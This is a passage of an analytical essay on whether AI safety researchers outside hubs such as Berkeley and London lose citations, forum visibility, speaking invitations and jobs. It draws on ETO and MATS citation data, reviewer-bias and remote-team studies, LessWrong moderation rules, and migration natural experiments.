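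A few highly cited papers can decide how countries compare on average citations. ETO identifies the 10% of safety articles with the most citations in each year. Of the 11,829 articles with American authors, 1,643 (14%) are in that group, and they account for about 68% of all citations to American articles. The average American article has 48.1 citations and the average British one 37.8, a lead of 27%. Outside the top group, the averages are about 17.9 and 15.9, so the lead falls to 13%. The gap is smaller still in the share of each country's articles that reach the top group, which is 13.9% for the United States and 12.7% for the United Kingdom.

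### The effect of age on MATS fellows' citations

Data on MATS fellows show how much the age of a paper matters. *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, part of the unsigned analysis of MATS admissions, uses a tracker of papers and citations for fellows since winter 2023–24. The tracker lists each fellow once, under the last stage they attended. Cohorts ending in ".0" are the main programmes, and those ending in ".1" are extensions.

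| Cohort | Mean citations, main programme only | Mean citations, extension |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41.7 (26 fellows) | 45.9 (25 fellows) |
| 6 | 33.0 (42) | 37.8 (33) |
| 7 | 10.3 (27) | 18.9 (46) |
| 8 | 0.9 (21) | 8.3 (75) |
| 9 | 2.2 (87) | Not given |

Fellows in cohort 5.0 have five times as many citations on average as those in 8.1, mainly because their papers are older and have had longer to be cited. The 8.1 fellows had months of extra research time, and more of them had published something (63%, compared with 54% in 5.0).

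The tracker has no breakdown by location, and adding one would not be enough for a fair comparison. Suppose half of the fellows in hubs came from cohort 5.0 and half from 8.1, while a fifth of the fellows elsewhere came from 5.0 and the rest from 8.1. Even if location had no effect, fellows in hubs would average 25 citations and those elsewhere would average 15.

Comparing fellows within a cohort avoids most of this problem, but the result can still depend on when citations are counted. In cohort 8, extension fellows have nine times as many citations as those who left after the main programme, while in cohort 5 they have only 10% more. The groups are small, so chance may explain much of this pattern. But if the extension mainly helps people publish sooner, an early count would exaggerate its benefit, and could exaggerate the benefit of a hub in the same way. Counting only the citations each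 paper receives in its first two years would give every paper the same amount of time to be cited, although papers less than two years old could not yet be included.

### What country figures show, and what they can't

ETO's data are the most detailed public figures on where AI safety authors work. The shares below are percentages of all safety articles from 2019 to 2024. An article with authors in two countries counts for both.

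| Country | Share of articles | Share of top-cited articles | Citations per article | Growth, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21% | 30% | 48.1 | 66% |
| China | 12% | 16% | 35.5 | 365% |
| Germany | 5% | 5% | 32.3 | 139% |
| United Kingdom | 4% | 6% | 37.8 | 119% |
| India | 4% | 2% | 13.0 | 1,481% |
| Canada | 3% | 4% | 39.8 | 137% |
| Australia | 2% | 4% | 50.9 | 177% |

India has the fewest citations per article, partly because its output has grown by far the fastest and, as in the MATS data, recent papers have had less time to be cited. The top-cited shares are less affected by age because ETO ranks articles within each year. India still does poorly on them, so age doesn't explain the whole gap.

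The figures are also sensitive to changes in the data. In ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covered 2018 to 2023, the United States had 30% of safety articles and 44% of the top-cited ones. The new shares are 21% and 30%. American research can't have declined that much when the data had gained only one year and lost one. ETO had also revised its records of authors' affiliations, as it explained in *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. Articles with no affiliation data count towards the world total but not towards any country. Articles without an English title or abstract are missing, which mainly affects China.

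These national figures don't show whether hubs matter, because an author in Ohio counts the same as one in Berkeley, and an author in Leeds the same as one in London. Australia has no hub but has more citations per article than the United States or the United Kingdom, which both have one.

ETO's list of the ten most productive organisations includes five American universities, two of them in the Bay Area. Berkeley's 412 articles average 84.4 citations and Stanford's 445 average 71.1, or 77.5 for the two together. Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh averages 90.3, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 73.5 and Georgia Tech in Atlanta 53.0. Weighted by number of articles, these three average 75.9, almost the same as the Bay Area pair. This comparison is crude, with no adjustment for the articles' age or topic, but it provides no evidence that researchers at a leading university need to be near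 San Francisco to be cited. It is much less informative about Jana, whose university isn't on the list.

Many safety papers have authors outside the well-known safety groups. In the 2026 part of the conference count, only 150 of 954 safety papers had a confirmed link to a safety organisation, programme or funder on the analysts' list. The analysts estimate that they missed about 10% of such links, too few to change the result much. Nobody has worked out how many of the other papers' authors live in a hub.

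### Who writes papers with whom

A researcher in Brno who works with well-connected co-authors could reach many of the same readers as a colleague in Berkeley. Researchers can measure such connections using co-authorship records, as Roytburg and Miller (2025) did in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* to study the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. They use "safety" for research on topics such as robustness, deceptive systems and catastrophic risk, and "ethics" for research on present harms such as bias and unfair decisions.

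One study began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. The researchers used a keyword search and then a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, by 20,690 authors. They then linked co-authors and measured the shortest chain between each safety author and each ethics author. About 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. A chain of five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random.

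Their best-known result, as worded in the abstract, is that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the links between the two fields. The detailed results instead concern the best-connected 5% of authors, who lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains between the fields. With shuffled labels the figure was still 86.4%, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network. A few people with many co-authors would link almost any two groups in it.

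Roytburg and Miller measured research communities, not geography. A safety researcher and an ethicist in neighbouring Berkeley offices could be many steps apart, while Jana could be one step from Berkeley through a co-author she has never met in person. The study also leaves out preprints, and its analysis of authors drops the 78% with only one paper in the collection, which would include many newcomers, wherever they live.

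The method could still be useful for studying location. An analyst could label authors "hub" or "elsewhere", measure how many steps separate them, and shuffle the labels to see what chance would produce. If researchers outside hubs were further from everyone else than chance predicts, finding them co-authors might help more than paying for them to move.

### When reviewers can see who wrote a paper

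An author's name may affect whether readers take a paper seriously enough to cite it. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, tested this at a computer science conference on web search and data mining. They split the reviewers at random into two groups, one of which could see authors' names and institutions. Each of the 500 submissions went to two reviewers from each group.

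Reviewers who could see authors' names had 1.63 times the odds of giving a positive review to a paper with a famous author, compared with reviewers who couldn't. The ratio was 1.58 for papers from a top university and 2.10 for those from a top company. If a paper had a 30% chance of a positive review with the names hidden, these ratios would raise it to about 41%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

Reviewers had also bid for the papers they wanted to read. Those who saw the names bid for 22% fewer papers and favoured the ones from top universities and companies. This complicates the result for reviews, since the two groups got their papers in slightly different ways. A reviewer might have picked a paper because they knew the author's earlier work. The experiment also ended before the final decisions, so it can't show how many papers lost a place at the conference.

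The effect was about prestige more than location. Skopec, Issa and colleagues (2020) report in *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion* that the odds ratio in the same experiment was 1.01 for papers from the United States and 1.15 for papers from the reviewer's own country. Neither differed reliably from 1, though the uncertainty was wide. They searched 3,501 titles and found only three randomised studies of geographic bias in any field. In one, 347 English clinicians rated the same abstracts twice, with the authors' institutions switched between rich and poor countries. The clinicians scored an abstract 4.5 points out of 100 higher for relevance when it seemed to come from a rich country.

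Other experiments with reviewers make the evidence less clear-cut. Tomkins and colleagues describe an earlier trial by Rebecca Blank with 1,498 economics papers, in which foreign authors and those outside academia did better when reviewers could see who they were. The results of a large field study described in UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025) were also less simple than many people expected.

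The findings about scores should matter less for AI safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences, which hide authors' names from reviewers, though reviewers can sometimes guess them, especially if they have seen the preprint. The bidding result probably applies more closely, because researchers scanning new preprints or forum posts see titles and names when they decide what to open. Jana's university would put her at a disadvantage there, but a colleague at Carnegie Mellon would benefit from a famous institution without living in a hub, as would Greg in Adelaide if his company is well known.

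### Remote teams and new ideas

Distance could also affect the research itself. *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2023) compared teams whose members all worked in one city with teams spread over two or more, using 20 million journal articles from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents.

Their measure was the disruption index, which looks at whether later work cites a paper in place of the research it built on:

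D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here *a* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* the number that cite both, and *c* the number that cite only the references. If these numbers are 30, 10 and 60, D is 0.2. A positive score means the paper tends to replace earlier work, and a negative score means the paper tends to extend it. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96.

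The share of papers scoring above zero was 28% for teams in one city and 22% for teams whose members were more than 600 km apart. Much of this gap came from other differences between the teams. After Lin and colleagues adjusted for field, period, team size and other factors, and compared the same researchers in both kinds of team, the shares were 20.4% for teams in one city and 19.5% for distant teams. Papers by more distant teams received more citations on average, and citations are the usual measure of influence.

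Their evidence on how teams divide the work is more relevant to someone like Jana. Nearly 90,000 papers in four journals included statements of what each author had contributed. Among 21,373 scientists who had worked in both local and remote teams, the chance of helping to conceive the research was 63% in local teams and 51% in remote ones. In remote teams, two authors with equal citation records had a 33% chance of conceiving the research together, but this fell to 23% when one had 10,000 times as many citations as the other. In local teams it stayed at about 34% whatever the difference. A junior researcher working by video with a famous mentor may therefore be given experiments to run more often than a say in what to study. A mentor could counter this by planning the project with the trainee before dividing up the work.

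The study compares local teams with remote ones, whether or not their members work in hubs. Three colleagues in Brno count as a local team, while a team split between Berkeley and London, both hubs, counts as remote. The study also excluded conference papers, where much AI safety research appears, and every paper with any author who lacked an affiliation. The affiliation rule cut the number of multi-author articles from 58 million to 22 million and would have removed many independent researchers.

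Other researchers have questioned what causes the pattern. According to Axios' *Remote collaborators don't generate as many breakthrough scientific ideas* (2023), the science journalist John Timmer suggested that scientists with a new idea may prefer experimental methods they already know, and so might have less need for a distant specialist. In that case, having a new idea would lead them to work in a local team.

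Researchers disagree about the disruption index, mostly over whether small teams are more disruptive than large ones. *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (2025) found that the disadvantage of large teams emerges as papers have longer to collect citations. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. Neither result is about distance, but they are a reason for caution here because three-quarters of the safety papers in the conference count date from 2025 or 2026, and their scores could change a great deal.

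The penalty may also have disappeared. *Disrupting Science* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) followed teams that began at one institution and then split up. Over the whole period from 1961, a split lowered a team's chance of producing disruptive work by about 2 percentage points, from an average of roughly 10%. In the 2010s the penalty faded and then became a benefit, which they attribute to video calls, shared documents and better broadband. But Lin and colleagues, who share an author with that study, found that the penalty persisted after they allowed for changes over time. The two studies define remoteness differently, since Chen and colleagues count two institutions in the same city as separate places. Almost all AI safety papers have appeared since video calls and shared documents became common, so estimates that give equal weight to the 1970s probably overstate what Jana loses by working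 from Brno.

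## Being heard at meetings, on forums and by decision-makers

Much influence never shows up in citations. A research lead may drop a project after reading a forum post but never cite the post, and a minister may follow advice given over the phone. The table separates three kinds of influence and gives a possible measure of each.

| Kind of influence | What to count | What to divide it by | Main weakness |
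|---|---|---|---|
| People read the work | Votes and replies on a forum | Posts the author published | Most readers leave no trace |
| People ask for a view | Invitations to speak, review or advise | Researchers with similar experience, or applicants if the event takes applications | Nobody records questions asked over lunch |
| A decision changes | Policies or research plans that adopt a proposal and name its source | Proposals the author sent | The change might have happened anyway |

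A researcher can reach one of these audiences without reaching the others. Jana might write a post that 3,000 people read and never hear from any of them. Ifeoma, before leaving Lagos, might send a memo to four officials in Abuja and see one of them copy a paragraph into a draft rule. Living in Berkeley could have helped Jana get invitations, but it probably wouldn't have helped Ifeoma's memo.

### How LessWrong ranks posts

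LessWrong is the easiest place for someone outside a hub to find readers in the field. Its "Latest" list ranks posts by age and karma, the score from users' up and down votes, so posts sink as they get older. According to LessWrong's *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*, logged-in users by default see a mix in which half the posts come from "Latest" and half from a recommendation engine that uses each reader's history.

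Half of the recommended posts have to be more than a year old, and only a fifth can be less than 30 days old, so a good post by an unknown author may still find readers long after it leaves the "Latest" list. But the engine is trained partly on clicks, and early versions favoured provocative titles. The site also boosts posts on rationality and on how the world works by default, which the team introduced when AI posts seemed likely to crowd out everything else. This puts AI safety posts at a slight disadvantage from the start, regardless of where their authors live.

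None of these rules mention location. Time zones could matter a little, because a post Jana publishes at 9 a.m. in Brno appears at midnight in California and is several hours old by the time readers there wake up. She can avoid this by posting in the evening.

Reputation probably matters more, because established users' votes count for more. According to a table by jimrandomh, a strong vote, cast by holding down the button, is worth 1 point from a newcomer, 6 from someone with 1,000 karma, 10 from someone with 25,000 and at most 16. If many of the most powerful voters lived in Berkeley and paid more attention to people they knew, authors there would have an advantage that the formula doesn't show. Nobody seems to have tested this.

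LessWrong's moderators also review every new user's first submission and publish the ones they reject, according to the site's *Rejected Content Section*. The site forbids first-time writers to include any AI-generated text. Read strictly, this rule would stop Mateus from drafting his first post in Portuguese and having a model translate it, a problem that few newcomers in London or San Francisco would have.

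### Getting onto the Alignment Forum

The Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team also runs, is much more selective. Its *Welcome & FAQ!*, updated in 2021, put membership at 50 to 100 people. Members can post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Forum. The team usually offers membership only after several existing members have become excited about someone's work, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough to join.

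The FAQ described the members as researchers at a group of organisations, and their collaborators. Of the seven organisations it named, six were in the Bay Area or London, and the other, the Future of Humanity Institute, was in Oxford. Some collaborators may have lived elsewhere, and the membership may have changed since, but in 2021 the people who decided what appeared on the Forum had strong ties to the hubs.

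The Forum also aims to include people with no professional or social connection to those organisations. Since August 2021, anyone has been able to submit a post. Each post appears on LessWrong immediately, and the team decides within three days whether to accept it on the Forum. If the team rejects a post, it explains why in at least one sentence. Jana can therefore get a decision without knowing anyone.

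Before that change, knowing someone could help. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a doctoral student working on interpretability describes applying twice in 2020 and hearing nothing. A co-author who was already a member then contacted a moderator he knew, which got the student an answer but not a membership. The moderator suggested posting on LessWrong for possible promotion, but the pair used the co-author's account instead. A member of the team later replied that the personal message had bypassed the usual process and reached someone only loosely involved with the Forum. A student in Berkeley could have made the same complaint, since it was about access to members.

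### What forum data could show about location

There seem to be no published data linking votes or replies on either site to where authors live. The organiser of the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* called its demographic questions the best view of who uses the site. About half of the respondents to the previous census lived in the United States, but country figures don't show who lives near a hub, and the answers aren't linked to respondents' posts.

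A researcher could get much further with public information:

1. List everyone who published a first AI safety post on LessWrong in a given year, including those whose posts the moderators rejected.
2. Find where each author lived on that date, from profiles, CVs or a short email.
3. Record the post's karma after a week, the number of replies from Alignment Forum members, and whether it reached the Forum.
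4. Compare authors in hubs with authors elsewhere who wrote on similar topics and had similar experience.

The published rejections are especially useful because they show who tried and failed. Pseudonyms are the main difficulty, since authors who hide their names may also hide their city and may differ from other authors. The study would also need many authors. If a fifth of first posts reached the Forum, comparing 100 authors in hubs with 100 elsewhere could reliably detect only gaps of about 16 percentage points or more, by the formula used for MATS. With 500 in each group, it could detect gaps of 7 points or more.

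### Who speaks at meetings

There seem to be no published counts of speakers, participants or mentors at AI safety events in 2025 or 2026 by home city. Many events publish speakers' affiliations, but as with papers, an affiliation doesn't always show where someone lives.

Even a complete list of speakers' addresses wouldn't show whether conferences favour people in hubs, because nobody knows what share of the field's experienced researchers live in them. Suppose 28 of 40 speakers at a conference live in a hub. That 70% would suggest favouritism if half of experienced researchers lived in hubs, but not if three-quarters did. Organisers could provide a better comparison by publishing how many people from each region applied, were accepted, asked for help with travel and got it. The travel figures matter because an invitation does Mateus little good if he can't afford to accept it. Small travel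 grants like those from Manifund's regrantors can solve that problem.

Organisers should count online attendance separately from in-person attendance, because someone who watches a recording in Recife can learn as much from the talk as someone in the hall, but the people in the hall won't know they watched. The number of questions that speakers take from online participants would better measure whether those participants are heard.

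### The conference that a hurricane cancelled

Better evidence on meetings comes from political science. The American Political Science Association's annual meeting, with nearly 3,000 presenters from more than 700 institutions, was due to start in New Orleans on 30 August 2012, but Hurricane Isaac forced the organisers to cancel it with less than 48 hours' notice. The programme was already complete, so it lists every paper that would have been presented.

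de Leon and McQuillin (2020), in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, compared these papers with those from the same meeting in 2009–2011. Papers from 2012 might have done worse for other reasons, so they also tracked papers from a similar meeting in the Midwest that took place every year. Their estimate is, in essence,

effect = (A₂₀₁₂ − A₂₀₀₉₋₁₁) − (M₂₀₁₂ − M₂₀₀₉₋₁₁)

where A is the share of papers from the national meeting that someone had cited, and M is the same share for the Midwest meeting. If A fell by 8 points in 2012 and M by 2, the cancellation would get the blame for 6.

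After adjusting for differences between authors and for trends, they found that the cancellation lowered a paper's chance of being cited within four years by 5.7 percentage points. Only 14.5% of the 2012 papers had been cited by then, so the estimate implies that about 20% would have been if the meeting had gone ahead. The data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to a loss of 11 points. Comparing papers by the same authors raised the estimate to 9.1 points. Comparing only closely similar papers from the two meetings gave 4.7 or 8.8 points, depending on the method, and neither figure was reliably different from zero.

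The losses were clearest among people like Jana. Authors outside the ten top-ranked institutions lost citations, as did those with few or no earlier publications, while authors at the top ten showed no reliable loss. The meeting seems to have helped less established authors mainly by getting them to finish their papers. Two years later, the 2012 papers were about 6 percentage points less likely to appear on Google Scholar. Well-published authors instead lost citations from the people who would have sat in the same session.

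The cancellation also made participants 16% less likely to write a later paper with someone else from the conference, according to a related study by de Leon, McQuillin and a colleague. The new partnerships that did form were more often within existing cliques. Participants didn't write fewer papers overall, so the cancellation mostly changed whom they wrote with. For a researcher without a clique, the change in coauthors could matter more than the effect on citations.

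The political scientists would have spent four days in New Orleans and flown home, so none of this shows that they needed to live near one another. The study also didn't compare meeting in person with meeting online, since those who missed the conference got only a printed programme in the post. AI safety may also work differently. Every session at the political science meeting had a discussant, whose job was to comment on the papers, whereas a newcomer with a poster at a machine-learning conference may get no detailed comments.

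### Ninety minutes in the same room

*A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* tested an even shorter meeting at Harvard Medical School. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues worked with administrators who were offering $800,000 in grants for medical imaging research. Anyone who wanted to apply had to attend one of three evening events in early 2012. The organisers randomly assigned the 402 participants to rooms of about 30 to 40 people, where for 90 minutes they took turns standing beside posters of their ideas and reading other people's. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with all the posters and everyone's contact details, so people in different rooms missed only the chance to talk to each other.

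Two people who attended on the same night but in different rooms had a 0.16% chance of applying for a grant together. For two people in the same room, the chance was 0.28%, or 75% higher. Both percentages are small because they cover every possible pair, and most pairs of scientists never work together. Nineteen pairs from the same room applied together, compared with about 11 expected if the room had no effect. In the simplest analysis, this difference of about eight pairs falls just short of statistical significance at the 5% level.

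Shared interests seem to have mattered. Eleven of the 19 pairs from the same room worked in the same clinical area, compared with 9 of the 33 from different rooms. If the same holds in AI safety, Jana would gain more from a small workshop on her own topic than from a large general conference.

The experiment doesn't clearly support moving to a hub, because all the participants already worked for one university system, whose two main hospital campuses are about three miles apart. They had lived in the same area for years without meeting everyone worth knowing. Colette could likewise spend a year in Berkeley without meeting the person best suited to work with her if nobody brings them together. But Boudreau and colleagues counted only grant applications submitted within about five weeks, so their main result doesn't show whether the new partnerships produced good research or would have lasted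 if one partner had lived in Brno.

Both studies support travelling to meetings, as does Kairos' high opinion of three-day workshops. The main machine-learning conferences of 2025 were in Singapore, Vancouver and San Diego, so Colette would have had to travel to them too, though Mateus would also have needed visas. A hub might still be worth more than occasional trips because residents can have such meetings every week. But neither study measured how much repeated meetings add to the first, which someone choosing between moving and visiting would need to know.

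### Is AI safety insular?

Even a well-travelled outsider will struggle to be heard if the people who set the agenda mostly listen to their friends. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes this criticism, describing funders and researchers who live and work in a handful of buildings in a few cities and have friends and partners at the companies whose models they study. It argues that people in such a group can mistake agreement for truth, and that a few ideas can take over the research agenda. One example is the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings. Researchers who study language processing complained that newcomers to the subject ignored mainstream conferences and reinvented existing methods.

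The article also shows how insularity can save time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, had recently been choosing people for a new team and found it much easier to deal with applicants he already knew than to vet "a random person from the internet". His preference was understandable, but its effect on Jana is the same as if he were prejudiced against Brno. Similarly, when David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers in 2023 why they didn't publish in academic venues, one reason they gave was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

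The usual reply is that much of the field's discussion happens in public. Adam Gleave, FAR AI's founder, told Transformer that people have usually seen the big machine-learning papers on Twitter before the conference where they appear. Anyone can post on Twitter or LessWrong, and Steven Byrnes has built a career in Boston largely by doing so. Public writing can also solve Altair's problem, since he would no longer see someone as a stranger after following their posts for a year.

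This reply makes a better case that remote researchers can get their work read than that they will be asked for their views. A public post doesn't get its author into a private conversation about what a lab should study next, and Byrnes is only one example of success. Writing for the forums can also hurt a researcher's academic reputation. Krueger has warned that some established academics think people on LessWrong are far too confident about things they know little about, so a post that impresses a grantmaker in Berkeley might make Jana's department take her less seriously.

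The criticism is also more about social circles than geography. A language researcher at Berkeley who never goes to the community's parties may be as much of an outsider as Jana. Dissent can also come from inside a hub. Dan Hendrycks, who called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided", runs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. Transformer offers interviews and examples rather than measurements, so it can't show how often outsiders go unheard. But if its account of groupthink is right, funders have a reason to seek out people who have stayed away, and those people would lose some of their value as critics if they moved to a hub.

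### Advising governments

Living in a hub helps least when the decision-makers are somewhere else. Of the capitals that matter most for AI rules, London is in a hub, but Washington, Brussels and Beijing are not. A researcher who moved from Washington to Berkeley would find it easier to meet Anthropic's staff but harder to meet anyone from Congress. Smaller governments often want advisers who know the local law and language, which would give Jana an advantage in Prague over almost anyone in San Francisco.

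Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal since the 1990s, is a well-documented example of a researcher advising governments from outside the hubs. After the first international summit on AI safety in 2023, the British government asked him to chair what became the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. He didn't have to move to London to lead the work. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the report.

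Bengio's case shows that governments will ask someone outside a hub for a view, but not that they changed any policy as a result, since the report deliberately avoids recommending specific policies. He is also a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and one of the most cited scientists in the world, so officials would have called him wherever he lived. Public consultations could provide better evidence about ordinary researchers. Many governments publish the responses they receive, often with the sender's name, and later explain which suggestions they adopted. An analyst could use these records to compare how often officials adopted proposals from people inside and outside the hubs, counting the submissions that officials ignored as well.

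## Self-selection, the timing of a move and missing location records

Better counts of hires, citations and invitations would still not show whether moving helps. Suppose a survey finds that 60% of people who moved to a hub hold a paid research post two years later, compared with 35% of people who stayed away. The move may explain some of that gap. The rest comes from self-selection, meaning that people who choose to move already differ from people who don't.

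### What the gap contains

The two parts add up as follows:

observed gap = effect on those who moved + difference that would have existed anyway

or, in symbols,

M₁ − S = (M₁ − M₀) + (M₀ − S)

Here M₁ is the share of movers who hold a post (60%), S is the share of stayers who do (35%), and M₀ is the share of movers who would have held a post if they had stayed at home. Nobody can observe M₀. If it is 50%, moving raised the movers' chances by 10 percentage points, and the other 15 points of the 25-point gap would have existed anyway. If it is 30%, moving added 30 points, and the raw gap understates the effect.

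Even a perfect estimate of M₁ − M₀ applies only to the people who moved. People who expect to gain the most are the most likely to move, so Jana might gain less from moving to London than Ifeoma did.

### How movers differ from stayers

At least six differences probably make the raw gap larger than the effect of moving, though each has exceptions.

| Difference | Why it probably widens the gap | What could narrow it |
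|---|---|---|
| Prior skill | Strong researchers get more offers that involve a move, and would do better anywhere | Someone with a good local post, like Jana, has less reason to leave |
| Money | Savings pay for a move and for a longer job search | Programmes such as MATS cover travel and housing for people without savings |
| Citizenship | A British or American passport makes it easier to move and to get hired | An American in Ohio can take a remote US job without moving |
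| Family ties | Caring for children or parents keeps people at home and takes time from research | A partner's salary can support years of independent work |
| Commitment | Determined people are readier to move, and keep applying after rejections | Some of the most committed stay to build a local group |
| Selection by programmes | Mentors pick promising applicants and bring them to a hub | MATS reserves remote places in its main programme for exceptional candidates |

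Studies of other migrants also suggest that movers tend to start with an advantage. Grogger and Hanson (2011) note that emigrants from poor countries usually have more schooling than those who stay.

Researchers have used a migration ballot in New Zealand to measure how much such differences matter. The country admits a quota of Tongans each year and draws names at random when too many apply, so the losers' incomes are a good guide to what the winners would have earned at home. McKenzie, Gibson and Stillman (2010), in *How Important Is Selection?*, compared the migrants with the losers, and then with Tongans who had never applied, as an ordinary survey would have to. In the second comparison, most of the usual statistical methods overstated the gain in income by 20–82%. If moving to a hub raised someone's chance of a job by 10 percentage points, errors of that size would produce an estimate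 of 12 to 18 points.

The survey captured only some of the ways in which the Tongan migrants were more skilled, so adjusting for what appears on a CV would remove only part of the error. The percentages don't carry over to AI safety, because income in Tonga is very different from research careers, but commitment and talent are just as hard to judge from an AI safety researcher's CV.

### When the job causes the move

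The timing of a move can produce a large gap in outcomes between movers and stayers even if they are equally able. Suppose 1,000 people outside the hubs apply for safety jobs, and employers hire 200 of them without considering where they live. Of those jobs, 120 require a move to a hub and 80 don't. Only the 120 people hired for the jobs that require a move relocate.

A year later all 120 movers have jobs, compared with 80 of the 880 people who stayed, or about 9%. The movers got their jobs first and moved because of them, but someone who surveyed both groups at that point might conclude that moving all but guarantees a job.

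The same thing happens when we compare hubs with everywhere else. Suppose another 1,000 people apply from inside the hubs, employers hire 200 of them too, and none of them leaves.

| Where people lived | Hired, in a hub | Hired, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| When they applied | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| A year later | 320 of 1,120 (29%) | 80 of 880 (9%) |

Grouping people by where they lived when they applied, as with Ifeoma's offer, avoids this mistake. The label "never relocated" makes it easy to make, because analysts can apply the label only in hindsight, after many of the successful people have left the group.

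People who move to a hub and then go home cause a similar error. Suppose 50 of the 880 had spent six months in Berkeley before applying, found nothing and returned. A survey of current addresses would count them among those who never moved, and their failures would make staying away look worse. Others move shortly before they apply because they expect it to help. A study that used only the address on the application form would count them as long-standing residents, so researchers should also ask applicants where they lived a year or two earlier.

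Classifying people correctly shows whether employers prefer applicants from hubs, but not how much refusing to move reduces someone's chance of a job. In this example, Jana's chance is 20% if she is willing to move. If she isn't, only the 80 jobs that don't require a move are open to her, and her chance is about 8%. Employers who ignore where an applicant lives can still put her at a large disadvantage by requiring her to move.

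### Scientists who had to leave the United States

Self-selection is much less of a problem when a rule makes some people leave and lets similar people stay. Students who come to the United States on a Fulbright scholarship must spend two years in their home country before they can return to work. In *The Effects of the Foreign Fulbright Program on Knowledge Creation in Science*, Kahn and MacGarvie (2012) followed 244 Fulbright students who had completed American doctorates in science or engineering. They matched each one with a foreign student from the same university and field who was free to stay, and where possible chose someone with the same adviser and from the same region.

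A 2008 draft of Kahn and MacGarvie's *How Important is U.S. Location for Research in Science?* sets out two conditions for estimating the effect of location by comparing Fulbright students with other students. The Fulbright students must leave the United States much more often than the comparison group, and the two groups must have similar research potential when they graduate. The first condition clearly holds. In the 2012 data, Fulbright students spent 76% of their years after the doctorate outside the United States, compared with 34% for the comparison group.

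Because the rule changed where people lived for only 42% of the time, the difference in output between the groups understates the effect of living abroad. The simplest correction is

effect of living abroad = (F − C) / (L_F − L_C)

where F and C are the average outputs of the Fulbright and comparison groups, and L_F and L_C are the shares of time they spent abroad. If Fulbright students averaged 8 papers and the others 10, the effect of spending every year abroad would be −2 / 0.42, or about 5 fewer papers. Economists call a rule used in this way an instrumental variable.

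Averaged over all countries, the Fulbright students' disadvantage was mostly too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but it depended heavily on how rich their home country was. The table gives the difference between Fulbright students and similar students from countries at the same income level, before any correction for time abroad.

| Home country's income per person | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|
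| Poorer than 75% of countries | 50% fewer | 86% fewer |
| In the middle | 34% fewer | 64% fewer |
| Richer than 75% | 17% fewer, not statistically significant | About 20% fewer, not significant |
| Richer than 90% | 5% fewer, not significant | 24% more, not significant |

The citation figures for the poorer countries may be too high, although the loss is large either way. The coefficients in the chapter's main results imply a loss of about 69% in the first row, and the appendix gives a different coefficient for what should be the same calculation.

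In the final version of the earlier draft, *How Important Is U.S. Location for Research in Science?*, Kahn and MacGarvie (2016) used the visa rule as an instrument and similarly found a large disadvantage from living in a poor country but none from living in a rich one. If the same holds in AI safety, Ifeoma had more to lose by staying in Lagos than Jana has by staying in Brno. The difference might be smaller than in laboratory science, because a researcher in Lagos can rent computing power over the internet but not a microscope.

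The 2008 draft found that scientists in even the richest countries were less often the last author on a paper, usually the head of the laboratory, and wrote fewer papers with Americans. It also found that leaving the United States hurt most for people who would probably have stayed if they could. That fits the suspicion that people who choose to move gain more from moving than the average stayer would.

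Leaving had one advantage in the 2012 study. After an adjustment for papers published before graduation, Fulbright students wrote 37% fewer papers with any American author but 65% more with authors in both their home country and the United States. Mateus could likewise connect researchers in Recife and Berkeley.

The second condition, similar potential, is harder to check. Fulbright committees choose on merit and sometimes place students at weaker universities than they could have entered, so Fulbright students may be better than the people they are matched with. But students who are set on an American career have a reason to avoid the scholarship, and some of them are probably among the most ambitious students. Stephan (2012), in *Comment on "The Effects of the Foreign Fulbright Program on Knowledge Creation"*, added that students who know they must leave may put less effort into research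 skills, and that professors may invest less in students who arrive with their own funding. A Fulbright student could then publish less because of weaker training rather than a worse location.

The sample also had an unusual mix of nationalities. It had 93 Fulbright students from Mexico but only 9 Mexicans in the comparison group, and no Fulbright students from China, India, South Korea or Taiwan, which together supply the most foreign doctoral students. Kahn and MacGarvie found that the Mexicans' results mostly resembled those of Fulbright students from countries with similar incomes.

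### Olympiad medallists who emigrated

*Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2021) tries to control for prior skill by using scores from a test people take before they choose where to live. It covers the careers of about 2,200 people who won medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, between 1981 and 2000. It counts anyone working in 2016 outside the country they had competed for as a migrant, and compares migrants with stayers who had the same score in the same year and competed for the same country.

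Weighted by citations, the mathematical output of migrants to the United States was about 5.2 times that of stayers, compared with 2.8 times for migrants to Britain and 3.2 times for migrants to other countries. Speaking at the International Congress of Mathematicians is one of the highest honours in mathematics. About 0.8% of stayers had done so, and the rate for migrants to the United States was 5.2 percentage points higher.

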